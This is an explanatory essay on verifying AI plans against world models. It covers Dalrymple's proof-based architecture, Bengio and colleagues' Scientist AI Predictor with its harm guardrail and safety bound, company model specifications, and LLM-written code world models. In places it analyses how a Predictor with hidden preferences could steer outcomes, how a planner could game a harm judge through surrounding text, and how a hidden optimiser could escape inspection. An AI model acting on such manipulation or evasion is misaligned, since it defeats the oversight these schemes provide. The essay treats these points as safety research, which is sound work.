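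There is much less reason to doubt that AI systems could find the proofs Dalrymple needed than there was when he published his list in 2023. In the early 2000s, Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns three-dimensional spaces, in fewer than 70 dense pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian later needed more than 500 pages to fill in the details. According to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), mathematicians and AI agents have since turned the argument into a complete Lean proof, doing most of the work in half a month.

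In December 2026, OpenAI published an AI disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It exhibits a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem. The accompanying papers also conclude that infinitely many such spaces exist. They reach the result by two routes, one of which builds on work by the mathematician Kim Morrison. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that only the other route has a Lean proof so far, and invites readers to use their own AI systems to work on the missing Lean proof.

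Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions express what they meant. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) therefore first checks whether the Lean statement matches the conjecture without hidden assumptions. Mathematicians can do this by reading the statement and its definitions, because a sphere is whatever its definition describes.

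The water plant needs a measurement of q as well as agreed definitions. If the true value were 0.30, the table above would still be a valid proof about plants with q up to 0.10, but the real chance of failure could be 0.0177. A more capable prover wouldn't detect the error, because the proof doesn't depend on the actual pumps.

Proofs that are easy to produce help with models indirectly. AI systems can prove that a simple model soundly abstracts a more detailed one, or derive thousands of predictions for engineers to compare with the plant's records. But the most detailed model still needs evidence from outside mathematics. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people would have to audit.

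### Can model checking scale?

A commenter on the 2023 list doubted that the verification step was feasible even in principle, because the world model would have far too many states and actions for existing tools. Some of these tools first build a complete table of what a neural network would do in each state. A verifier could stop at a set limit and miss some states, or it could group states together, in which case its result would depend on how good the grouping was.

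The worry is reasonable. Forty plants with three conditions each have 3⁴⁰ joint states, or about 12 quintillion, without counting pipes or households. The most demanding test by Nazeri and colleagues involved a robot described by four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing each into 30 parts gave 810,000 regions. The standard method ran out of memory on their laptop. Their method used about a twenty-third of the storage because it keeps separate ranges for each of the four numbers. It took a little over two hours with the largest dataset. It relies on the random disturbances to the four numbers being independent. With eight numbers, the same grid would have 656 billion regions.

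Dalrymple agreed with much of the objection. He accepted that a verifier has to group states, that AI systems would learn most of the groupings, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he argued that a poor grouping need not make the answer wrong. Interval models can give sound bounds on a system with infinitely many states in finite time. If the bounds were too loose, the plan would again fail without causing a catastrophe.

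He seems right about soundness, which the pendulum experiments demonstrate, provided the assumptions behind the ranges hold. But an architecture that never worked would not protect anyone from other people's AI systems. Dalrymple didn't expect existing methods to scale either. He proposed that AI systems search for certificates that combine several kinds of argument, so that no single grid has to cover the whole world. This would require a way to build large models from components, which he called the hard part and the one to work on first.

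The proofs of 2026 make this hope more plausible, because a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. The argument about the storage tank, for example, covers every day the town might have. Such arguments exist only where a system has structure they can use, such as a water level that can't jump or a plant that affects its neighbours only through a few pipes. Engineers often design water systems this way, but nobody designed economies or public opinion to have such structure, and no one has yet shown that a useful certificate about them exists.

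## Can the model be written in ordinary language instead?

Suppose the region runs short of water one summer, and the specification must require the scheduler to share the water fairly. Engineers can easily give "fairly" an exact definition, but there are several to choose from. Say two neighbouring houses have 300 litres a day between them, and one person lives in the first and five in the second. Equal shares per household would give each house 150 litres, while equal shares per person would give the first house 50 litres and the second 250. Another definition might put a patient who needs home dialysis ahead of everyone else. Each definition would seem unfair to some residents. With the word "fairly", residents can state the goal before they agree on a definition, and the word also applies to cases that nobody has thought of yet.

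The words "harm" and "consent" have the same advantage over any formula that might replace them. More people could also take part in the review, because residents who would never read a Markov decision process could still object to the sentence "a short interruption does no harm".

The drawback, as with the plain-text description of the plant, is that someone or something has to interpret the sentences. Worden argues that people understand one another because they share a common ground, the overlap between their models of the physical, social and mental worlds. He thinks language models have no stable representation of this common ground and that a reliable AI system would need an explicit, symbolic one. If he is right, a textual model would still depend on a formal one.

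Today's interpreters can give very different answers depending on the surrounding text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this effect in language models answering factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 79.4% correctly when the question stood alone and 22.4% when a false statement came first. Accuracy also fell after a true statement, and even after the model's own earlier answer. Larger models may be steadier. But if an interpreter like this judged whether plans were harmful, a planner could get a more favorable verdict by choosing the text around the plan.

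### The Scientist AI Predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to keep the expressiveness of language while giving its sentences a precise role. Their Predictor, the central part of the Scientist AI, assigns probabilities to statements. Each statement is a variable that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" asserts nothing, so it would have to be rephrased as a statement such as "Yoshua uttered Hello!".

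The first step is to prepare the data. A program turns raw sources into statements and marks each record as either a factual observation or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. For the water plant, the statements might be:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| "The outlet gauge read 2.1 bar at 06:00 on 3 March." | Factual observation, since an instrument measured it |
| "The shift supervisor wrote in the log on 3 March: the filter is fine." | Communication act, true even if the filter is worn |
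| "The filter was worn on 3 March." | Hypothesis, which the Predictor has to assess |
| "The plant will fail by 24 March if nobody services it." | Question that an operator might ask |

Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else people have written enters the data as a claim with a source and a date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ, which states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. It is true that the society stated this, but the claim itself should get a negligible probability.

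An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns to imitate the people who wrote it, including their errors, lies and goals. The Predictor must instead learn to explain the text. Whenever somebody asserts x, its training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations.

The second step is to train the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on the data:

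P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n records, x is the context of a question and y is the statement being assessed. The prior P_0 is meant to be broad and to favour causal models with short descriptions. The Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), approximates P_n(y | x), because nobody could compute the posterior exactly.

Suppose 20% of filters like the one at the plant are worn. The supervisor writes "fine" 95% of the time when the filter is fine and 40% of the time when it is worn, since an overhaul would ruin a holiday weekend. The log entry alone therefore lowers the probability that the filter is worn to about 9.5%. If a reading as low as 2.1 bar occurs 70% of the time with a worn filter and 10% of the time otherwise, both records together give:

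(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.42

The Predictor can answer "Is the filter worn?" separately from "What would the supervisor write?" The reporter in the vault example could conflate these two kinds of question.

The third step involves a second network, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question. If an operator asks whether the plant will fail by 24 March without a service, the Explainer might propose "The filter was worn on 3 March". The Predictor estimates how likely that statement is, then how likely failure is in each case, say 27% if the filter was worn and 0.5% if it wasn't. The average is:

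0.42 × 0.27 + 0.58 × 0.005 ≈ 0.12

There are too many possible statements to consider them all, so the system samples a few sets of them and averages the results. It can show these statements with its answer, and an engineer who doubts one can check the filter. The training objective also penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. But the causal mechanisms that connect the statements mostly stay inside the network, so people can read a trace of the reasoning but not the whole model.

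### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that shops will run out of bottled water can cause the shortage by prompting people to stock up. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might then learn to influence events so that they are easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that favours one version of a Predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. The Predictor may still forecast those effects, and records of what happened may enter the data for a later training run, like any other observation.

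Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast of the chance of an upward move becomes correct once released, provided it lies between one quarter and three quarters. A Predictor with a hidden preference could therefore steer the number while remaining perfectly accurate. To prevent this, they require that swapping futures the prior treats as equally likely leave the training process unchanged. A Predictor that itself has this symmetry can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −10. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which outcomes have a mirror image elsewhere, and they do not work out how far it extends in the real world.

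### The guardrail

The last step decides whether to release an answer. Designers choose a harmful event H and can describe it in ordinary language, for example "more than 100 residents fall ill from the tap water this year". A program around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it withholds the answer. It compares the two in log-odds:

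increase = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A negative result counts as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Suppose an operator asks whether the plant will get through the next three weeks without a service, and the honest answer is 88%. If she sees that number, she may postpone the service, and the chance of an outbreak is 0.4%. If she doesn't see it, she calls the crew, and the chance is 0.2%. The increase in log-odds is about 0.69, so with α = 0.5 the scaffold withholds a good estimate because of how people would use it.

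Log-odds are sensitive to ratios when harm is unlikely, which makes them useful for rare disasters. But an answer that raised the chance of an outbreak from 50% to 60% would increase the log-odds by only about 0.41, so the scaffold would release it. The comparison also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, but a maintenance scheduler can cause an outbreak by doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves a 25% chance of an outbreak, an order that leaves a 20% chance passes, even if a better order exists. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis, and that an agent would need a conservative default action.

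They argue that the posterior can handle vague words by keeping several readings open. If "fall ill" might include an upset stomach, the Predictor gives that reading some weight, which raises the estimated harm. But the Predictor still averages over the readings, as it does over hypotheses about the plant, while Dalrymple's verifier takes the worst case in the set. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same policy, as the average and the worst case did for the plant's three-week limit. The margins that Bengio and colleagues recommend mainly cover the gap between the Predictor and the posterior, so they would not remove this difference.

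### The safety bound

Even with an honest target, training could produce a Predictor that departs from it in a dangerous way. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that at every step t of training:

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

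To define the two factors, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous fraction of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands can't be larger. But the theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that both factors are small.

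For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm results only if the Predictor misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20000 would make all 10,000. They call this illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. The figure depends heavily on independence, because a Predictor that always underrated the danger of soothing language could make all 10,000 errors through that single fault. An appendix gives a more careful geometric argument, but it too weakens if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

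For C_bad, they argue that training should not specifically select for dangerous Predictors, since no part of the training signal rewards harmful consequences. Any enrichment would have to come from accidental correlations. This is plausible but hard to verify. A good Predictor has to model people who plan and deceive, and networks that do this well may be more likely to contain planning machinery of their own. If so, the dangerous fraction could be larger in the low-loss bands that training is meant to reach.

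The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for what follows from its definitions and requirements, so the two kinds of support are fairly easy to tell apart.

| Proved, given the stated conditions | Assumed or argued informally |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference among futures that the prior treats as equivalent | The prior and the data collection are neutral |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Both factors are small for the harms that matter |
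| If the Predictor converges to the posterior, unjustified confidence becomes rare | Training does converge, and words keep their intended meanings |
| In the limit, the guarded Predictor is as safe as the guarded posterior | The guarded posterior is itself safe enough |

Researchers could test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, though Bengio and colleagues point out that a search that found none would not establish it.

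The bound limits the chance that training has produced a Predictor whose errors combine to cause H, whereas Dalrymple's certificate applies to a particular plan. The bound doesn't cover a single accidental error, and at a water plant one wrong answer about a chemical dose could be enough to cause H.

### What the Scientist AI leaves open

Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the program that prepares the data but give no finished algorithm. Some of the program's decisions would be difficult. The plant's gauge reading counts as a measurement if it comes straight from the instrument, but an operator may have typed it into a spreadsheet or copied the previous day's number. Marking too much as fact would pass people's errors on to the Predictor, while marking too little would leave it few direct observations for checking claims.

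It is also unknown whether the posterior would reflect the relevant hazards. The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the posterior's estimate of harm because the true probability is unknown. Suppose nobody has recorded that a new pipe coating releases a poison. The posterior may then give the coating a low probability of harm. A Predictor that matches the posterior exactly would approve the coating, yet it would not be dangerous under the theorem's definition. More computing power would bring the Predictor closer to the posterior but would not add the missing evidence.

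The Explainer can reveal only what the system can put into words, and some of the network's beliefs may not correspond to any sentence. Bengio and colleagues accept that an unwanted optimiser could in principle hide in what the system can't express. They argue that it would still have to produce coordinated errors to do harm, so the argument then depends on R_shell and C_bad. It is also uncertain what the sentences mean to the system. "The filter was worn" might come to track what a careful engineer would write rather than whether the filter was worn, and the two nearly always agree. Bengio and colleagues propose to test for this with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or a claim.

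Moral statements are harder, because people disagree about whether they can be true or false at all. The system can record that somebody said "torture is wrong" without settling this, but Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would converge on moral truth. People also have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues think a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but that their scheme needs less, because H affects only the guardrail and not the training of the Predictor. This seems right when the system only answers questions. If the Predictor guards an agent that searches through thousands of plans, the agent may find one that H fails to cover. The paper does not address the safety of such agents.

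The last gap is that small effects can add up. Suppose each of 30 answers raises the log-odds of an outbreak by 0.09, just under a threshold of 0.1. If the effects add, a risk of 0.2% becomes about 2.9%. Bengio and colleagues mention a risk budget for the whole period as one possible remedy and leave the details to future work.

### Goals in text without an explicit world model

AI companies already use ordinary language to describe how they want their systems to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on them. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains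 that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Both documents are specifications without an explicit world model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm under the Spec includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A scheduler that followed this would have to use whatever its network has learned about filters to predict what happens to them if it skips the spring service. If the town then lost its water, investigators would struggle to tell whether the system had misjudged the wear or taken a lax view of harm. If the world model and the specification were separate, they could check each one.

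Anthropic and OpenAI use these texts to train and guide their models, but this is a weaker control than a verifier that blocks a plan. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* analyses the constitution in these terms. Anthropic relies heavily on explaining its reasons, though in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) it acknowledges that bright-line rules make behaviour more predictable. The manager's limit on maintenance hours was such a rule, whereas "Keep the town's water safe" is a standard, which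 states the right goal but doesn't specify how to judge a borderline case.

These texts also require less than a planner's goal would. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October version, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. This avoids giving the system a vast objective to optimise, but the system must still work out what effects following its instructions would have in the world.

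Because the documents are public, outsiders can dispute their wording, though the companies decide what to change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he asks how and when Anthropic will amend its text. Ordinary language also doesn't guarantee a wide readership. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility.

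### Between sentences and code

Some proposals keep recognisable words but restrict how they fit together. The semantic web, a set of standards for publishing data that machines can combine, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨plant 1, has condition, Degraded⟩. Each term has a web address, so a German and a Portuguese report can refer to the same plant. In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, Soru (2026) proposes attaching a probability to each triple. Actions would change the graph these triples form, observations would update the probabilities, and formal definitions would constrain them.

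If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Lead contamination is a kind of contamination, so it can't be more probable than contamination in general. Checking for coherence can show that something is wrong without showing which number to change. Soru gives the example of a vision system that reports a 0.9 probability of a cup and a 0.6 probability of a container. Every cup is a container, so a program would adjust the numbers until they are consistent. The smallest adjustment, by ordinary distance, sets both to 0.75. But if the system was right about the cup, the probability of a container should have risen to at least 0.9.

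Definitions can also supply steps that a language model may skip. Soru reports that leading models often recommend walking to a car wash 100 metres away because the distance is short. With a few triples, a program can work backwards from the goal of washing the car. Only a car wash can wash the car, and washing requires the car and the car wash to be in the same place, so the car has to move.

In a larger example, a home-security agent sees a person with a box at the gate at 22:04 and has to decide whether to raise the alarm. It combines the local burglary rate from the police, delivery hours from the carrier and the household's list of orders. If the household cancels an order, one probability changes, and the household can see how that affects the conclusion. The agent can also consider switching on a floodlight, expecting that a burglar would leave and a courier would stay.

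Nobody has built the whole system. Soru notes the lack of standards for recording where probabilities came from, and accepts that the numbers language models produce vary with the phrasing. Deciding whether two names refer to the same thing is also uncertain, and exact calculation over large graphs can become intractable.

Another route is to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, which Soru calls increasingly practical. But the sentence "A worn plant can break down without much warning" has more than one reasonable translation. One translator might give a worn plant a 10% chance of failure each week. Another might add a "badly worn" stage between worn and failed, with a 30% chance each week of moving to the next stage. The first translation gives a worn plant a 10% chance of failure over one unserviced week and 27% over three, while the second gives zero and about 22%.

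The translation therefore reveals an ambiguity that readers might have missed. Engineers can try to resolve it by checking the plant's records for failures that came within a week of the first signs of wear. If the records don't settle it, a verifier can keep both programs in its set and require a plan to pass under each. If a system instead kept only the second program and didn't report the ambiguity, its inference would be exact, but its conclusion that the service can wait a week might be wrong.

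### Formal and textual models compared

| | Formal model | Triples with probabilities | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Pressures, stocks and failure rates; "fair" only once somebody has chosen a definition | Whatever the shared vocabulary has terms for | Almost anything, including "fair" and "consent" |
| What a machine can check | Whether a policy stays within a limit in every model in the set | Whether the probabilities fit the definitions and one another | Very little by fixed rules; an interpreter can give a judgement or a probability |
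| Where ambiguity remains | In the designations that link terms to the world | In the definitions, and in which names refer to the same thing | Potentially in every sentence |
| Who can contest it | People who can read the notation | People who know the vocabulary, and the source of each number | Most adults, though they can't see how an AI system will interpret it |

Equations may be best for some parts of a model, such as water pressure, and ordinary language for others, such as consent, which an equation is unlikely to capture. A region could use formal models for its plants and written descriptions for its obligations to residents, but somebody would have to specify how the two connect. For example, a rule that no interruption may cause "serious hardship" can't constrain a pumping schedule until someone estimates how many hours without water amount to serious hardship for different households.

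Formal models give exact results, which tend to obscure weak evidence. The bound of 0.00591 looks the same whether the ranges behind it come from ten years of records or from a guess made in a meeting. A proof can also discourage reviewers from asking whether its terms mean what residents think they mean.

Text tends to hide disagreement. Residents and engineers might all approve "interruptions must be short" while the residents are thinking of hours and the engineers of days. A contradiction between two sentences can also go unnoticed for years because nobody has worked out what each one requires in the same situation.

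A forgotten hazard is easier to notice in a formal model than in one written in ordinary language. A toxicologist can see that lead is missing from the plant's formal model. But the sentence "the water must not harm anyone" already covers lead, so she would find nothing to correct, even if the system interpreting it never takes lead into account. To discover that, she would have to ask the system about a plant with lead in its water.

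## Can AI systems write models that people can read?

A toxicologist can notice that a formal model omits lead only if someone has written the model, and a model of a whole region's water supply would be far longer than the few lines for a single plant. Dalrymple's architecture leaves most of the drafting to AI systems. Since 2024, researchers have tried this on a small scale by having language models write world models as programs, mainly for games and simulators.

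### Propose, test, repair, plan

The usual method starts with records of what happened when an agent acted. A language model reads these records, sometimes along with a description of the rules, and writes a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Ordinary software runs the program on the records and reports any wrong predictions, which the language model uses to fix the code. Once the program reproduces the records, a planner uses it to compare possible actions.

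In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write such programs for board games, with functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and detect the end of the game. At Connect Four, a search algorithm using one of these programs won 29 games to 1 against the language model that wrote it, which chose its moves without search. The paper's language-model calls cost about $2 in total.

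Larger worlds need many small rules. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, give examples that a language model wrote after watching someone play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. This is a simplified version of one:

```
class MakeStonePickaxe:
    def applies(self, state, action):
        return (action == "make stone pickaxe"
                and state.wood >= 1
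                and state.stone >= 1)

    def effect(self, state):
        state.wood -= 1
        state.stone -= 1
        state.stone_pickaxe += 1
```

Someone who has never programmed could probably work out what this rule means, and someone who knows Crafter could see that it is wrong, because it doesn't say that players have to stand near a table to make a pickaxe. Every player who succeeded was near a table, so the rule agrees with all the successes in the records. Only a failed attempt away from a table would reveal the mistake.

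The method largely goes back to WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024. WorldCoder writes a single Python program for the whole environment and assumes nothing happens by chance. PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues published in 2025, combines many small programs. Each one predicts part of what will happen, and the system learns how much weight to give it. Combining them this way allowed for some randomness and was enough to model Atari games.

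### OneLife: learning rules from a single game

Khan and colleagues built OneLife to learn from little experience in a world with many chance events. In OneLife, a language model plays one life of Crafter without any rewards. It has general knowledge of survival games but not of this one's rules, and its only instruction is to discover as many of those rules as it can. For each change observed in the game, a language model writes a candidate rule like the one above.

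Many candidates are wrong or contradict each other. For example, one rule keeps skeletons where they are and another moves them at random. OneLife combines the rules that apply in a given situation by multiplying their predictions:

P(outcome) ∝ Π φᵢ(outcome)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ is the probability that rule i assigns to the outcome, and θᵢ is a weight learned from the records. A rule with weight zero has no influence. For example, a rule might give a skeleton an 80% chance of staying put and a 10% chance of moving each way. If that rule has a weight of one half and no other rule applies, the chance of staying put falls to about 59%.

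To test prediction, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with 6 to 10 false ones, each of which broke a rule of the game. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time. The figure was 10.8% for the same rules with weights learned by PoE-World's method, 8.5% for random guessing and 0% for WorldCoder. When OneLife generated the next state itself, it got about 9 of roughly 150 entries wrong. But most entries don't change from one step to the next, so a model could get most of them right by copying the current state.

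OneLife was also tested on planning, with two ready-made plans for each of three tasks. It picked the better plan every time, though random guessing would do that one time in eight. In one task, the player has to defeat two zombies. In the actual game, making a sword first does twice as much damage per second as fighting at once, but in OneLife's model it does only about 20% more. A model this rough can help someone choose between two very different plans, but it would be a poor basis for a proof.

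The system also had help that engineers at a real plant would not get. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that the language model could read the entire state, including how much wood the player has and where each zombie is, as variables that people had already chosen and named.

### OPINE-World: text, counts and code

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, removed much of this help. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player sees only coloured pixels and has to work out what the objects are, what they do and what counts as winning. Their system keeps its model in three forms:

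- Notes in ordinary language describe the objects and any half-formed ideas. In a game about matching colours, one note suggested that grey might be a neutral target on some levels.
- A table counts what has happened to each type of object after each action.
- A Python program makes definite predictions, which a planner can use.

The counts help the system find missing variables. Suppose a player has pressed "right" ten times, moving on six of them and staying put on four. The games involve no chance, so something else must explain the difference, and the language model looks for it. Here it is whether a wall is in the way. The system scores its uncertainty about a group of observations as

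1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations)

This gives 0.45 for the mixed group. After the split, it gives 0.14 for the six open squares and 0.20 for the four blocked ones. The agent can then use its actions on things it understands less well.

The main score rewards finishing levels in few actions compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% alone. With OPINE-World, it scored 78.4% and finished 20 of the 25 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% alone, and with OPINE-World it scored 84.3% and finished 21 games. Without the counts, OPINE-World with Claude scored 58.2% and finished 12 games.

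Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which removing the counts changed how far the system got. The full system discovered 920 distinct effects, and the version without counts discovered 449. But the programs written by the version without counts reproduced 96% of the effects it had seen. It could write the code well enough but had mostly failed to collect the evidence.

The notes also helped, since in tests on five games, a version without them needed more actions and more rounds of repair for each level it cleared. The system can use notes to keep track of two possible explanations and record why it abandoned a third, while a program can implement only one. This is a good reason to keep text next to a formal model, at least while the model is unfinished.

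Courtis and colleagues also compared OPINE-World with WorldCoder on eight small puzzles that suit both systems. OPINE-World mastered all eight and WorldCoder mastered five, though WorldCoder needed fewer attempts on two of them.

The method for finding missing variables is harder to use outside such games. If a Degraded plant fails in four weeks out of ten, there may be a hidden cause, such as cold weather, or the failures may be partly due to chance. A system that always assumed a hidden cause could keep splitting the records until it had assigned a cause to every failure, including those due to chance.

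### Model Discovery Agent: choosing experiments

The system in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) keeps a pool of candidate models, weighted by how well they explain the data so far, and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It uses a language model to generate new candidates only when the existing ones predict badly.

In one benchmark, the task was to find the formula for the speed of a simulated chemical reaction from seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. The system started with three measurements and chose 22 more. It generally predicted the reaction's speed under new conditions better than another system, which combines a language model with a search over formulas and had the same number of measurements.

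Some results after 15 measurements show how prediction and understanding can differ. For a reaction slowed by an inhibitor, Murphy's system produced a formula that passed the prediction test, even though it multiplied the true law by three factors that don't belong there. The rival's formula for the same reaction raised temperature to the power 25.8 and multiplied the result by about 10⁻⁶⁹. That formula is readable, but it doesn't explain the reaction, and it also predicted badly. For another reaction, Murphy's system chose a law of the wrong form and failed the test, while the rival passed.

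Another benchmark uses a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. Each virtual patient has 13 hidden variables, and the system receives only noisy glucose readings and insulin levels. After six episodes of meals and insulin doses, the system predicted the effects of new meals and doses better than the alternatives. One of its models had only six variables, so good predictions did not require the patient's full physiology. Murphy scores prediction rather than recovery of the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can lead to the same predictions.

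### Advice between people and programs

People may be able to contribute to such models without reading code. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied an agent that learns the rules of simple video games both by playing and from written advice. It keeps 20 candidate programs and updates their weights with Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a candidate program, E is the agent's experience, and L is the advice. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed T would write that advice. Suppose someone who believed yellow was deadly would write "yellow kills you" with probability 0.2, and someone who didn't would write it with probability 0.01. The advice then multiplies the odds that yellow is deadly by 20.

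The study had 120 human participants and 10 games. Advice from earlier human players reduced the typical number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. The agent could also give advice by having the language model describe the agent's best program in words. People who read this advice learned significantly faster than people who had no advice, and about as fast as people who had human advice.

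About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a person and an agent had both read that green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched one in the first three rounds, so they didn't discover that the blocks were harmless. The agent also had trouble with messages like "orange is like terminator", which human players readily used.

People and AI systems can therefore use language to share simple rules when they already agree on what the objects are. Language also loses information. In one game, players could survive in two ways. When agents passed advice down a chain, a message could describe only one of these ways, which sometimes steered later players away from the other.

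These participants read advice and never saw the program. The main experiments on OneLife, OPINE-World and Model Discovery Agent also did not test whether people understood the programs, either by asking them to predict what a program would do or by asking them to find a mistake in it. Claims that these programs are readable rest mostly on their format. Samaei and Sahneh (2025), in *EpidemIQs*, came somewhat closer by having human experts review the work of AI agents that model epidemics. The experts rated quality and technical correctness, but the study did not test whether readers would catch a planted error.

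### When several programs fit the same data

Suppose a new disease appears, and two language models each write a simple program to simulate its spread. In both programs, infected people infect others at a rate β per day and recover at a rate γ per day.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recovery rate γ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Early growth per day, β − γ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
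| Average infectious period, 1/γ | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| People each case infects, β/γ | 3 | 1.67 |
| The same after vaccinating half the population | 1.5 | 0.83 |

Both programs predict the same number of infected people in the first weeks, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But if half the population gets a vaccine that fully prevents infection, the epidemic keeps growing in program A and ends in program B, where each case then infects fewer than one other person. Doctors could find out which program fits the disease better by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

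Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) defines a class of models as strongly identifiable from a kind of data if no two different models in the class predict the same data. This is usually too strict, since two programs might differ only in the names of their variables. Under a weaker definition, models that predict the same data need only be equivalent for the purpose at hand.

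*Tycho* (2026), another system for ARC-AGI-3, treats two programs as equivalent if every policy would get the same results in both. A safety specification could similarly test whether the same policies are acceptable under both programs, a test that Programs A and B fail.

More data of the same kind may not help. At the water plant, suppose crews have always serviced a Degraded plant at once. Then however many years the records cover, they contain no information about how quickly a neglected plant fails, which the town needs to know if the crews go on strike. An experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulated software project. The system had to choose among 108 possible sets of rules. When it only observed, it stopped making progress, and no amount of further observation could identify the rules. It did much better when it chose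 its own actions.

Even when records could contain a rare event, they may miss it by chance. If a rule matters in a fraction r of random test runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín tested this with a tie-breaking rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A set of 40 random games would miss the rule 36% of the time. If a water main bursts in one week out of a thousand, ten years of weekly records have about a 59% chance of containing no burst.

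A program without the tie-break rule passed its tests and was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. Yet the planner won 40% of its games with this program, compared with nearly 50% with the true rules. The language models did not add the missing rule when later examples showed it at work. OPINE-World did infer rules that nobody had described, so the failure may be a weakness of this setup and these models, but it suggests that more examples are not always enough.

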